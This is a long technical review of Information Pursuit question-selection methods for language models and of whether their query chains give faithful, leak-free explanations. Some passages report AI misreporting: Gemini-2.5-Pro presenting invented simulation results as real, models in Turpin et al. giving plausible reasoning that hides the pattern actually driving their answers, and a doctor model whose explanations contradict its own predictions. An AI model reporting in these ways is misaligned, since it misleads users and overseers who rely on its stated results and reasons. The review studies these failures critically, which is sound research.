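Suppose the set should contain the true label 90% of the time. The program takes 100 calibration cases, each with a known label and a history of $k$ answers, and records the probability that the model gives to the true label in each case. It uses the tenth smallest of these 100 numbers as the threshold $\tau_k$. For a new history $S$ of the same length, the prediction set is

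$$C_k(S) = \{y : \hat P(y \mid S) > \tau_k\}$$

If the new case is drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, its true label's probability is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. In 91 of those places it lies above the threshold, so the set contains the true label with a probability of $91/101$, or 90.1%. (Chan and colleagues print the 91st smallest value as the threshold, which would leave the true label out about nine times in ten. Their measured coverage is far higher than that, so this is presumably a misprint.)

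This helps when a model is always overconfident. If it gives 97% to its top label after every answer, the entropy is always low, even if that label is right only half the time. But if the true label often gets only 0.2%, the threshold drops to about that level and the sets grow. Their size then reflects how often the model has been wrong at this stage of the questioning.

### From set size to bits

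A theorem by Correia and colleagues connects the two measures. With $\alpha$ for the permitted share of misses, $N$ for the number of calibration cases and $\alpha_N = \alpha - \frac{1}{N+1}$, the entropy that remains has an upper limit:

$$H(Y\mid X) \le \lambda_\alpha + (1-\alpha_N)\log_2 \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|$$

$$\lambda_\alpha = h(\alpha) + \alpha\log_2|\mathcal{Y}| - (1-\alpha_N)\log_2(1-\alpha)$$

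One can read the terms as the number of bits needed to name the label in two steps. Stating whether the label is in the set takes up to $h(\alpha)$ bits. If it isn't, which happens at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, naming it takes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|$ bits. If it is, naming it takes at most the logarithm of the set's size. The last term of $\lambda_\alpha$ corrects for the fact that sets containing the label may be larger than average.

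For 20 labels, 90% coverage and 100 calibration cases, $\lambda_\alpha$ is $0.47 + 0.43 + 0.14 = 1.04$ bits. The limit is therefore 1.04 bits when the average set size is 1, and $1.04 + 0.91 \times 2 = 2.86$ bits when it is 4. Twenty labels have at most 4.32 bits of entropy, so the limit is uninformative once the average set has more than about 12 labels.

C-IP picks the question with the smallest limit. Since $\lambda_\alpha$ is the same for every question, this is simply the question that leaves the smallest prediction set on average:

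$$q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{q\in Q}\; \log_2 \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,|C_{k+1}(S_k \cup \{(q,q(X))\})|\;\big|\; S_k\big]$$

Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a bison, tiger, shark or eagle, and every answer is correct. Asking "has fur?" always leaves two possible animals. Asking "has horns?" leaves one a quarter of the time and three otherwise, an average of 2.5. The rule therefore selects the question about fur, as information gain does.

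### A small set can hide a large entropy

The two rules don't always agree, because the question with the smallest upper limit on entropy may not be the one with the smallest entropy. Suppose the threshold is 4%. One question would leave two labels at 50% each, giving a set of two and an entropy of 1 bit. Another would leave one label at 90% and two at 5% each, giving a set of three but an entropy of only 0.57 bits. C-IP asks the first question because its set is smaller, although the program could name the right label 90% of the time after the second question and only 50% of the time after the first.

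The coverage guarantee is also weaker than the selection rule requires. The rule compares questions for a given history, and the theorem would apply only if the sets were 90% reliable for that history. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this. Three questions from a list of 85 can follow one another in 592,620 ways, and each resulting history would need its own calibration cases. They instead use one threshold for each history length, calibrated on histories with randomly chosen questions or, where the model writes its own questions, on histories from plain prompting. Coverage could then average 90% while being 98% for five histories out of six and 50% for the sixth. C-IP also chooses its questions, so its histories are not a random sample. If the model is overconfident only after answers about diet, the sets after those answers will be too small, and C-IP will tend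 to select questions about diet.

Chan and colleagues also mistakenly equate Information Pursuit's stopping condition, that no query has any information gain, with a remaining entropy of zero. Zero gain means only that another answer would not change the entropy. If the bison and the tiger remain and the only question left is "lives in water?", the gain is zero but the entropy is 1 bit. A prediction set with a single label doesn't imply certainty either. At 90% coverage, that label can still be wrong one time in ten, and the limit on the entropy is the 1.04 bits calculated above.

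In practice, C-IP stops when the standard deviation of its uncertainty estimates for the available questions is small, meaning the estimates are nearly equal. This happens when every question is useless, but also when every question is equally useful. If the only questions were "has horns?" and "lives in water?", C-IP would stop before asking either, although each question is worth 0.81 bits of information.

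### Twenty animals

The 20 Questions tests use 20 animals, including the giraffe and the Siamese cat. The questions come either from a fixed list of 85 attributes, with expert answers, or from the language model, which suggests a few new ones at each step. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a 2024 method included for comparison, works through a small tree of possible questions and answers, up to three steps deep, and adds up the information gained along each branch. It can only handle yes-or-no answers. The table gives the share of games won with Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five runs.

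| Method | Questions | Yes-or-no answers | Free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Pursuit with entropy | fixed list | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C-IP | fixed list | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Information Pursuit with entropy | written by the model | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| C-IP | written by the model | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | written by the model | 0.57 | not possible |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that C-IP leads with free-text answers, 0.83 against 0.65. The 0.65 has a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Switching from yes-or-no answers to sentences made a much larger difference than switching from entropy to prediction sets. A sentence such as "This animal primarily inhabits grasslands and savannas, rather than dense forests" can carry more than one bit. A query is also supposed to be a fixed function of the input, but with free-text answers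 it isn't. For the fixed list, the researchers generated ten sentences for every question about every animal, and the program draws one at random.

With yes-or-no answers, Uncertainty of Thoughts won 57% of its games and C-IP won 37%. Looking ahead probably helped Uncertainty of Thoughts, but the two methods' games also differed in length. The published averages imply that Uncertainty of Thoughts used all 20 questions in the games it lost, while C-IP's lost games ended after about 12. Still, Uncertainty of Thoughts needed only 8.8 questions on average in the games it won, compared with 12.1 for C-IP.

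Five well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify one of 20 animals. The success rate was only 0.29 after about 11 correct answers, which suggests that the language model is the weak part because it draws the wrong conclusions from good evidence.

The accuracy curves that accompany the table use lenient scoring. The model guesses after every question, and a game counts as won from its first correct guess onwards. A player who ignored the answers and named one of the 20 animals at random each turn would be right at least once in 64% of games. One published example ends after the single sentence about grasslands, when the model correctly guesses a zebra, though giraffes, elephants, rhinoceroses and lions were also on the list.

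Another reason to doubt that better estimates of uncertainty explain the gains is that C-IP does not seem to need precise ones. It estimates the average set size from four randomly drawn cases, but in tests with yes-or-no answers it did about as well with one case as with eight. With one case, it judges a question by a single imagined answer rather than an average. Chan and colleagues suggest that some randomness in the choice of question may help.

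With two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-small, C-IP was better than plain Information Pursuit when the questions came from the fixed list, but no better than plain prompting when the model wrote them. These models often guessed the animal early, and the confirmation ("Is the animal a dolphin?" "Yes") became part of the calibration histories. The true label had a probability near 1 in almost all of these histories, so the threshold rose to nearly 1 and the prediction sets stopped being informative.

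### Patients made from exam questions

MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, turns questions from American medical licensing exams into consultations. One language model plays the doctor and gets a short opening statement, an exam question and four possible answers. Another plays the patient and has a list of facts from the original case. Chan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for both roles and tested it on 290 cases from internal medicine, 217 from paediatrics and 108 from neurology.

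C-IP was more accurate than Information Pursuit with entropy at every step in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about equal in neurology. The samples are small. The researchers divided each specialty into three equal parts for estimating set sizes, calibration and testing, and rotated them. In neurology each part has 36 patients, so one patient changes test accuracy by almost three percentage points. The neurology prediction sets also contained the right answer less often than intended, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set. The program draws 200 calibration cases with replacement from only 36 patients.

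The entropy limit is almost uninformative in these tests. Four options have at most 2 bits of entropy, and the researchers aimed for 80% coverage in internal medicine and paediatrics and 70% in neurology. At those coverage levels, the limit exceeds 2 bits once the average set has more than about 1.7 options, or 1.2 in neurology. Set size may still be a useful score there, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

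The doctor doesn't have to think of the questions either. Chan and colleagues first tried one list of questions for all patients, but the answers were too often unknown. They then had a language model turn each fact in a patient's record into a question with that fact as its answer. C-IP therefore chooses the order in which to reveal facts that an examiner thought worth including. If the list has a question about serum ferritin, someone has already decided that ferritin matters for this patient. A real doctor has to think of the test first, and a fair trial of questioning would include questions that turn out not to help.

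The patient model still couldn't answer some questions, and the doctor model handled one of these gaps badly. In a case of suspected meningitis, the patient model couldn't answer a question about the three typical symptoms, and the doctor model's written explanation counted the missing answer as further support for the diagnosis. In the case of an anaemic girl, the doctor model correctly chose a deletion of alpha-globin genes. In its explanation, however, it argued for a different disease, called the alpha-globin answer incorrect and then selected it as the closest option available. Chan and colleagues rightly present both cases as examples of correct predictions, but the model's explanation of a chain is separate from its prediction and can contradict it.

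### Doubt about the answer instead of the label

A question's information gain can be calculated as how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the label, as in C-IP, or as how much knowing the label would reduce uncertainty about the answer, as Jahangiri and colleagues did in 2017. The two quantities are mathematically equal, but a language model's estimates of them can differ because its probabilities for labels and for answers may not be consistent with each other.

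Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use the second form. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by expected information gain, and the method is Information Pursuit with other words for its parts. It has no list of labels. The language model proposes a varied set of candidates, such as animals, and the program discards any candidate for which the model finds an earlier answer implausible. The remaining $N$ candidates count as equally likely. The model then proposes questions, and for each question and each candidate $n$ the program reads off the probability $p_n$ of a yes if that candidate were the hidden target. The estimated gain is

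$$h\Big(\frac1N\sum_n p_n\Big) - \frac1N\sum_n h(p_n)$$

Suppose there are four candidate celebrities, and the probability of a yes to "Is this person European?" is 95% for two of them and 5% for the other two. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is only 0.29 bits, because the answer is nearly certain once one knows the person, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If the question is instead "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" and the probability is 50% for everyone, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Several earlier methods used only the first term and would rate the metal question at least as highly as the European one.

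Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 100 hidden animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. They also removed its parts one at a time. The table shows the percentage of animals identified within 20 questions.

| Model | Plain prompt | BED-LLM without the filter | BED-LLM with doubt measured over targets | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 25 | 70 | 93 |
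| Mistral-Large | 33 | 53 | 83 | 95 |

The filter matters most. Without it, GPT-4o kept including animals that earlier answers had ruled out and did worse than with a plain prompt. Measuring uncertainty about the hidden target instead of the answer lowered the score by 12 to 25 points.

This last result counts only partly against C-IP. Choudhury and colleagues argue for measuring uncertainty over whichever is simpler, the target or the answer. In their games the answer is simpler, because it is yes or no while the target can be any animal. C-IP got its best results with 20 known labels and whole-sentence answers, where the labels are simpler. C-IP did poorly with yes-or-no answers, and there measuring uncertainty over the answers might well have been the better choice, but Chan and colleagues did not try it.

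*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies the same idea to a shopping assistant. The program has a list of all the products, tracks the exact probability that the customer wants each one, and uses a language model only to estimate how likely each answer would be. Its questions gathered more information and made it more likely to find the right product.

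### What newer models can do unaided

C-IP and BED-LLM exist because language models are bad at updating probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether that is still true. They invented proteins and laboratory tests, gave the models all the relevant probability distributions, and compared the models' posteriors with the exact ones. After one test result, the correct posterior was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from 2026, produced 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to answer immediately, but produced the correct figures when it could reason in writing first.

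Reasoning alone wasn't enough when the calculation had no closed formula. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a 2025 model, correctly identified that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, and it presented invented results as real. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct value was 26%. With access to a Python interpreter, it wrote and ran the simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct values.

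Filbry and colleagues also repeated the 20 Questions comparison on 40 animals with three open reasoning models from 2026. They told each model to list up to ten animals that fit the answers, think of up to ten questions, work out the expected information gain of each and ask the best one, all within its own reasoning. This single prompt matched or sometimes beat BED-LLM throughout the game. A year earlier, asking a model to pick the most informative question from a list of candidates had worked far less well than calculating the gain outside the model.

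The premise behind C-IP therefore looks dated, at least for models that can reason before they answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave its probabilities without any reasoning, the condition in which Filbry and colleagues also found large errors. Newer models still have one weakness that matters here. Their probabilities are much less consistent across conversations than within one, and C-IP and BED-LLM score questions by comparing numbers from many separate prompts. In separate chats, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 during 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140, although any close below $140 is also below $150. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios contained such contradictions for almost every combination of model and rule that Filbry and colleagues tested. In a single conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10%,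 and Gemma's answers conflicted in one scenario out of 30. These tests used forecasts rather than animals, but the problem is the same for any method that collects its probabilities one prompt at a time.

Reasoning about each question or scoring it from outside is slow. Two other groups trained models to ask good questions immediately, much as V-IP replaced G-IP's sampling with a network. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning, with one reward for each question's expected information gain and another for guessing the target early. The models trained on games about 1,000 things in 20 categories, such as fruit and rivers. On animals and plants, which were not in the training categories, the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled, while one with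 14 billion improved by only 4.2 and 1.8 points. Both ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM, which still did better in two of the four comparisons.

The skill hardly carried over to medicine. On MediQ, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. Hartmann and colleagues call this good transfer for the smaller model, mainly because it committed to fewer wrong answers (33.4% instead of 36.1%). The larger model committed to slightly more wrong answers. An improvement of less than one point is weak evidence that training on guessing games teaches a model to question patients.

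Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, found the same limit with another kind of training. Their teacher is a small program, rather than a language model, that keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the largest expected gain. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate its games on three puzzles. In one, the player tests inputs to work out three hidden logic circuits, and the share of puzzles solved completely rose from 0% to 93%. In another, the player looks for a secret word from a list of 40, and the average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. Little of what the model learned carried over to a puzzle left out of its training.

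Li and colleagues trained one version of the model to write down the teacher's current beliefs before each question, such as how much a customer seems to value each attribute of a film. This helped considerably in recommending films, where a model that had copied only the teacher's questions gathered the information but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. It made little difference for the circuits, because the answers themselves are most of the solution. The written beliefs are also this line of work's closest equivalent to the row of probabilities beside each answer in a V-IP chain. A reasoning model given a plain prompt, like the one that matched BED-LLM, returns only the next question, so readers have to go through its reasoning to learn why it asked that question.

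## What the chain guarantees about a prediction, and what it does not

Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) described V-IP's prediction as "solely a function of this sequence of query-answer pairs" and concluded that the pairs explain it completely. That is a stronger claim than can be made for a language model's written reasoning, which shows what the model wrote before it answered. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already required that nothing outside the explanation affect the prediction. They argued that other readable models only behave roughly like their explanations.

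### Why nothing else can affect the prediction

The claim follows from how the parts connect. For an input $x$, V-IP repeats the first two steps below until it stops after $L$ questions, and then makes its prediction:

$$q_{k+1} = g(S_k), \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{(q_{k+1},\, q_{k+1}(x))\}, \qquad \hat P(Y) = f(S_L)$$

The input $x$ appears only in the answer $q_{k+1}(x)$. The stopping rules don't use $x$ directly, because they depend on posteriors, which the predictor computes from histories.

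A second photograph that would get the same answers as the first to every question in the first one's chain will get the same chain and exactly the same posterior. Both start with an empty history, so the querier picks the same first question for both. The answers match, so the histories still match and the second question is the same too, and this continues to the end of the chain. Repainting the bird's tail, or even replacing the bird with another species, would not change the prediction unless it changed one of the answers. A saliency map doesn't provide this guarantee, because the network behind it computes the label from every pixel, including those the map doesn't highlight.

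Changes to the method can break the guarantee. In the medical tests of C-IP by Chan and colleagues, a complete explanation would also have to include the information the doctor model received before its first question. Each patient had a separate list of questions, so two patients with identical answers so far could get different next questions. The choice of question could therefore reveal something about a patient that is not in any of the answers.

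### The contrast with written reasoning

A language model that reasons before answering has no such bottleneck. It computes its answer from both the original request $x$ and the reasoning $r$, so the relevant probability is $P(\text{answer} \mid x, r)$, not $P(\text{answer} \mid r)$. The reasoning may contain everything that affected the answer, but the architecture also allows the model to take its answer from something in the request and write reasons to fit it.

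Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that the second case occurs. They placed worked examples before a multiple-choice question and ordered the options so that the right answer in the examples was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to choose (A), and they gave plausible arguments for that answer that didn't mention the pattern. Newer models still have a direct path from the request to the answer, so to get V-IP's guarantee, one would have to delete the request and have a model answer from the reasoning alone.

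Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, accept this weakness because they want language models to explain themselves in conversation and adapt to what the listener already knows. They acknowledge that this may sacrifice completeness, and they consider methods that inspect a model's internals a better fit for high-stakes uses. C-IP combines both kinds of explanation, since the doctor model writes a summary after the questioning ends. That summary has no guarantee, and in the anaemic girl's case it gave reasons against the model's own prediction.

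### Complete and still unreadable

A complete explanation can still be impossible to understand. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this point about neural decision trees, in which a trained network at each branch sends an image left or right. The path through such a tree determines the prediction, just as a chain does. But when they show bird photographs that went left and right at the first branch, nobody can tell from them what the branch tests.

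A chain can be complete, short and accurate even if none of its lines describe the bird. Suppose an answerer recognises all 200 bird species and has numbered them from 0 to 199. When the program asks "yellow belly?", the answerer gives the first binary digit of the species number as a yes or a no. For "forked tail?" it gives the second digit, and so on. Eight binary digits can distinguish 256 species, so a predictor trained on these answers would always be right after eight questions.

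The 2022 paper compares the chain to a code for the input, but notes that an ordinary code can use any yes-or-no function of the input, whereas Information Pursuit uses only a tiny, readable selection of these functions. This restriction prevents the species-number trick only if each answer reports what its question asks for, which is true of a thermometer reading but may not be true of a trained network's output.

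### The network behind the answers

Most of the computation happens before the first answer is produced. CLIP and Concept-QA together have about 150 million parameters, while V-IP's predictor for the birds has about 1.5 million, going by the layer sizes that Chattopadhyay and colleagues list. The chain shows the answers that come from CLIP and Concept-QA, such as "Yellow belly: yes", but not the reasons for them.

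Readers often don't need an explanation of how an answer was produced. Anyone who can see the photograph can check an answer about the belly, and doctors rely on blood tests without following the chemistry. But this applies only when people can check the answer, as the 2024 definition of an interpretable history requires.

People can also audit an answerer one question at a time before anyone uses it. The 2024 annotators took 2.4 seconds per judgement. At that rate, checking 100 photographs per question would take about 14 hours for the 208 bird questions and about 300 hours for the 4,523 ImageNet questions. If the answerer's true accuracy on a question is 80%, its accuracy on a sample of 100 will usually be within 8 points of that. An ordinary image network has no intermediate results that a person could check in this way.

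### The network behind the probabilities

A neural network also computes the posterior from the chain, and the chain doesn't explain that computation. A reader can see how much each answer changed the probabilities but not why.

How much an answer changes the posterior also depends on the order of the questions. In the exclusive-or case, the first answer leaves the posterior unchanged and the second determines the label, whichever question comes first. The column of posteriors is therefore accurate for the order the program used, but it doesn't measure how important each fact is.

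This network is at least much easier to examine than one that works on pixels. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations, so someone could run the predictor on all of them and print a complete table of its predictions for those five questions. The table would need 1,024 rows for ten answers, 34 million for 25 (about the average for the birds), and about $10^{15}$ for the 50 of an ImageNet chain. Completeness is therefore most useful for short chains, where a person can check both the answers and how the predictor uses them.

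The guarantee also doesn't make the posterior correct, as V-IP's overconfidence on FashionMNIST showed.

### Histories that no image produces

V-IP trains its networks on only a tiny share of the possible histories. There are about $2 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose ten of the 312 bird questions. In the first training phase, Chattopadhyay and colleagues make 500 passes over about 6,000 photographs, with one random history per photograph in each pass. That gives about 3 million histories, of which only about 10,000 contain exactly ten answers. The second phase concentrates on histories that the program reaches, so the missing histories probably matter little in ordinary use.

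They matter more when a person edits an answer. The training histories, though random, contain answers about a real image, but an edited history may not fit any image, as when "has wings: no" appears beside "blue wings: yes". The correct posterior is then undefined because no inputs match the history, yet the predictor still produces probabilities that look confident. The edit of "a nest" by Chan and colleagues may have created such a history, although the prediction was correct.

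A true correction can make a prediction worse. Suppose sharks and snakes are equally likely, and an answerer says yes to "lives near water" for only 20% of sharks but 60% of snakes. The predictor learns these rates. When the answerer says no for a photograph of a shark, the predictor correctly favors shark, with a probability of 67%. If a person then corrects the answer to yes, that probability drops to 25%.

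Developers could reduce these problems by including human corrections in the training histories, letting the querier choose new questions after an edit, and warning the user when no training image matches the edited chain. For yes-or-no answers, checking for a match takes only a simple search.

### Leakage

The shark example works because the answer carries information about the label that its wording doesn't convey. This is leakage, and it has a natural measure. Let $c$ be the true answer to a question and $a$ the answer that the network gives. The leakage is what $a$ still reveals about the label once $c$ is known:

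$$I(a;Y \mid c)$$

This leakage is zero if the network's errors are random. But suppose a network answers "a wet nose" correctly for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and answers yes for every ship. Its answers are 90% accurate, which would look good in an audit. After "an animal: no", four labels remain: airplane, automobile, ship and truck. The true answer about a wet nose is no for all four, so it gives no information about which label is correct. The network's answer separates ship from the other three and gives 0.81 bits, all of it leakage. In the finished chain, the explanation for predicting "ship" is that the object is not an animal and has a wet nose.

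Information gain can't tell this kind of information from the honest kind. For any history $S$,

$$I(a;Y\mid S) \;\le\; I(c;Y\mid S) + I(a;Y\mid c,S)$$

The greedy rule maximizes the left-hand side, regardless of which term on the right contributes to it. Researchers could also use the inequality to test for leakage. If a network's answer carries more information about the label than the true answer would, the excess must be leakage. The bird dataset has human annotations for its original questions, so researchers could make this comparison for those questions, allowing for annotators' mistakes.

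Researchers first studied leakage in concept bottlenecks. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept scores encode more than the concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully solve the problem. A radiologist would see no meaning in a bone spur score of 0.62 rather than 0.58, but a predictor can use the difference. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion, but relied on post-hoc methods, which have their own weaknesses.

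Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, identified two causes of leakage. The list of concepts may be too limited to determine the label, or the network that predicts the concepts may be too simple to represent how they occur together. In both cases, leaked information can make up for what is missing. One of their remedies is a side channel, which passes extra, unnamed features directly to the predictor. Gao and colleagues say such designs give up some of the match between model and explanation for better performance.

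V-IP has no side channel, so a limited question list lowers its accuracy instead. Its answerer is finished before the querier and predictor start training, so V-IP's own training can't reshape the answers to suit the label. Jointly trained bottlenecks lack this safeguard. Learned queries weaken it, because training then selects phrases for how well their answers separate the labels.

Newer work tries to measure leakage directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defined one score for excess information about the label and another for excess information about other concepts. The scores predicted well how a model would respond when people corrected its concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended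 on the classifier used to estimate it. Nobody appears to have applied any of these measures to V-IP chains.

### Recovering the image from 512 scores

CLIP scores are especially open to leakage, for a reason that has nothing to do with training. In the version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, which Chan and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the vector for an image has 512 entries, and so does the vector for a phrase. Each score is the dot product of the two. If the phrase vectors form the rows of a matrix $T$, the scores are

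$$s = T\,\mathcal{I}(x)$$

With 512 phrases, none of whose vectors is a weighted sum of the others, $T$ has an inverse and anyone can recover the image vector exactly:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = T^{-1}s$$

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. If the image vector is $(0.6,\, 0.8)$ and the phrase vectors are $(1,\, 0)$ and $(0.8,\, 0.6)$, the scores are 0.6 and 0.96. The first score is the first entry of the image vector. The second entry, $b$, satisfies $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6\,b = 0.96$, so $b = 0.8$. The calculation is the same whatever words the two phrases contain. Standardizing the scores doesn't prevent it, because anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation can undo that step.

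All of GPT-3's lists except the one for CIFAR-10 have more than 512 phrases. If 512 of the phrases in a list are independent in this sense, a predictor that receives every score has the same information as a black box that receives the image vector, and calling the scores "blue color" or "medium size" doesn't restrict the predictor.

A short chain reveals less than a long one. For a fixed direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions capture on average a share $k/d$ of its squared length. With 512 dimensions, ten random phrases would capture about 2% of a direction that separates two species, 50 would capture about 10%, and 512 would capture all of it. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) similarly proves that when a concept bottleneck uses random concepts, its error in copying a linear classifier shrinks as the number of concepts grows, and disappears once there are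 as many concepts as dimensions. In the paper's experiments, random concepts could classify well when the model could use many of them, so it compares bottlenecks at a fixed, small number of concepts per class, such as five. The result also helps to explain why phrases made of random words identified birds well only in large numbers.

The average for random directions probably underestimates what leaks through a V-IP chain, because the querier picks the phrases whose scores are most useful. Each score is a number with many decimal places, and a reader can't tell how much of it comes from the phrase and how much from the rest of the picture.

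### A class label inside the answers

Concept-QA replaces scores with yes or no, which closes this route. But its training targets used the class label, and this can bring the label back in. For a concept $C$, let $A_C$ be the set of classes for which GPT answered "yes" or "depends". The target is the rescaled CLIP score if the photograph's class is in $A_C$, and zero otherwise. The network doesn't receive the class, so the best it can do is predict the average target for the image:

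$$p(C \mid x) = P_{CLIP}(C \mid x) \times \sum_{y \in A_C} P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor measures how well the phrase matches the picture. The second is the probability that the picture shows one of the classes in $A_C$. A network that minimizes its training loss must therefore classify the picture, at least roughly, before it answers.

Suppose two photographs have the same rescaled CLIP score for "stripes", 0.8, and GPT labels stripes as salient for zebras but not for horses. If the first photograph has a 90% probability of showing a zebra, the ideal output is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the answer is yes. If the second has a 30% probability, the ideal output is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the answer is no. The answers differ only because the likely class differs, so a chain that gives "stripes: yes" as a reason for "zebra" is partly circular.

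This problem is older than Concept-QA. The 2023 bird experiments by Chattopadhyay and colleagues also used each species' majority answers for training, and a network can learn these answers perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its features. An audit might not reveal this, because by Saralajew and colleagues' figures, an answerer that did so would match the annotations of individual photographs about 82% of the time.

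Concept-QA's answers are still much more accurate than thresholded CLIP scores, and people also use what they know about a class. Someone who recognises a shark will assume that it has gills without looking for them. The shortcut may also be hard to avoid. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. It can then be easier for a network to infer the concept from the class than the class from the concept. Testing the network on photographs in which the two disagree, such as a tiger in a costume or a plain horse painted with stripes, would show which one it infers from the other.

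### Five wrong answers in a bird chain

On the birds, Concept-QA answered 80% of the test pairs correctly, and V-IP asked an average of 24.7 questions. If the same accuracy applies to the questions in the chains, an average chain has about five wrong answers. If errors are also independent, only about 0.4% of chains of this length have none. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that 67% of the predictions were right, so nearly every correct prediction would come from a chain with at least one wrong answer.

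The first assumption may not hold, because the test pairs weren't limited to questions that V-IP asks. V-IP may tend to ask questions that Concept-QA answers reliably, because errors reduce information gain. But it also tends to ask questions for which yes and no are about equally likely, and these may be harder than average. At 90% accuracy, a bird chain would have about 2.5 wrong answers on average, and about 7% of chains would have none.

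Right predictions from partly wrong answers don't prove that anything leaks. A predictor can outvote random errors if there are enough good answers. Information theory shows whether there are. To be right a share $A$ of the time among $n$ equally common labels, a predictor needs at least

$$\log_2 n - h(A) - (1-A)\log_2(n-1)$$

bits of information, where $h(A)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $A$. The table divides this by the explanation length and compares it with the most that one answer could provide if its errors were random and equally likely for yes and no.

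| Dataset | Expected wrong answers per chain | Bits needed per answer | Most bits per answer with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Birds | 4.9 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Places365 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | 6.4 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Only the CIFAR-10 result, the puzzle already noted for Concept-QA, is impossible under these assumptions. It is still impossible if errors are more common for one answer than the other, although that raises the limit to at most 0.42 bits. On the other four datasets, random errors could explain the results, but only if the questions were well chosen. On the bird dataset, each answer would need to provide about 60% of the maximum information it could carry.

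The bird chains are therefore consistent with leakage but aren't evidence for it. Researchers could test for leakage by replacing every answer in a set of chains with a person's answer and running the predictor again. Accuracy should rise if the predictor uses the answers as their wording suggests, but could fall if it has learned to treat them as signals with another meaning, as in the example of the shark and the snake. Several of the 25 lines in a current bird chain are probably false, even when the species is right.

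### What yes-or-no answers limit

Yes-or-no answers limit leakage. A chain of $L$ answers can take at most $2^L$ forms, so it carries at most $L$ bits about the image. When chains vary in length, the limit is their average length. The program decides when to stop from the history alone, so no finished chain is the beginning of a longer one, and a standard theorem on codes applies. An average CIFAR-10 chain carries at most 5.5 bits about anything in the photograph, too few to reconstruct a vector of 512 numbers or the picture itself.

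But a label contains much less information than a picture. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits, and identifying one of 200 bird species takes 7.6. The chains on both datasets are long enough to encode the entire label, and the imaginary answerer that gave binary digits needed only eight answers. The limit rules out the wholesale recovery possible with CLIP scores, but a yes-or-no chain can still contain a hidden code for the class.

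An audit can look for this by comparing, for each question, the error rates of different classes that share the same true answer, not just by checking overall accuracy. If ships get a false yes to "a wet nose" far more often than trucks do, the answer leaks information about the class. With 20 photographs for each of 200 species, one question would need 4,000 human judgements, which would take less than three hours at the pace of the 2024 annotators. The first question would be a sensible place to start because it is the same for every photograph.

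### Whether chains help people

All these arguments concern what a chain contains. Experiments are needed to find out whether it helps people understand a model better. No published study of Information Pursuit seems to have tested whether a chain helps people predict what the model will do, notice when it is wrong or make better decisions. The papers that introduced V-IP, its version with CLIP scores and Concept-QA include no user study. For Concept-QA, people judged single answers rather than explanations.

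Evidence from other readable models is mixed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. People who could see how a model with few features worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

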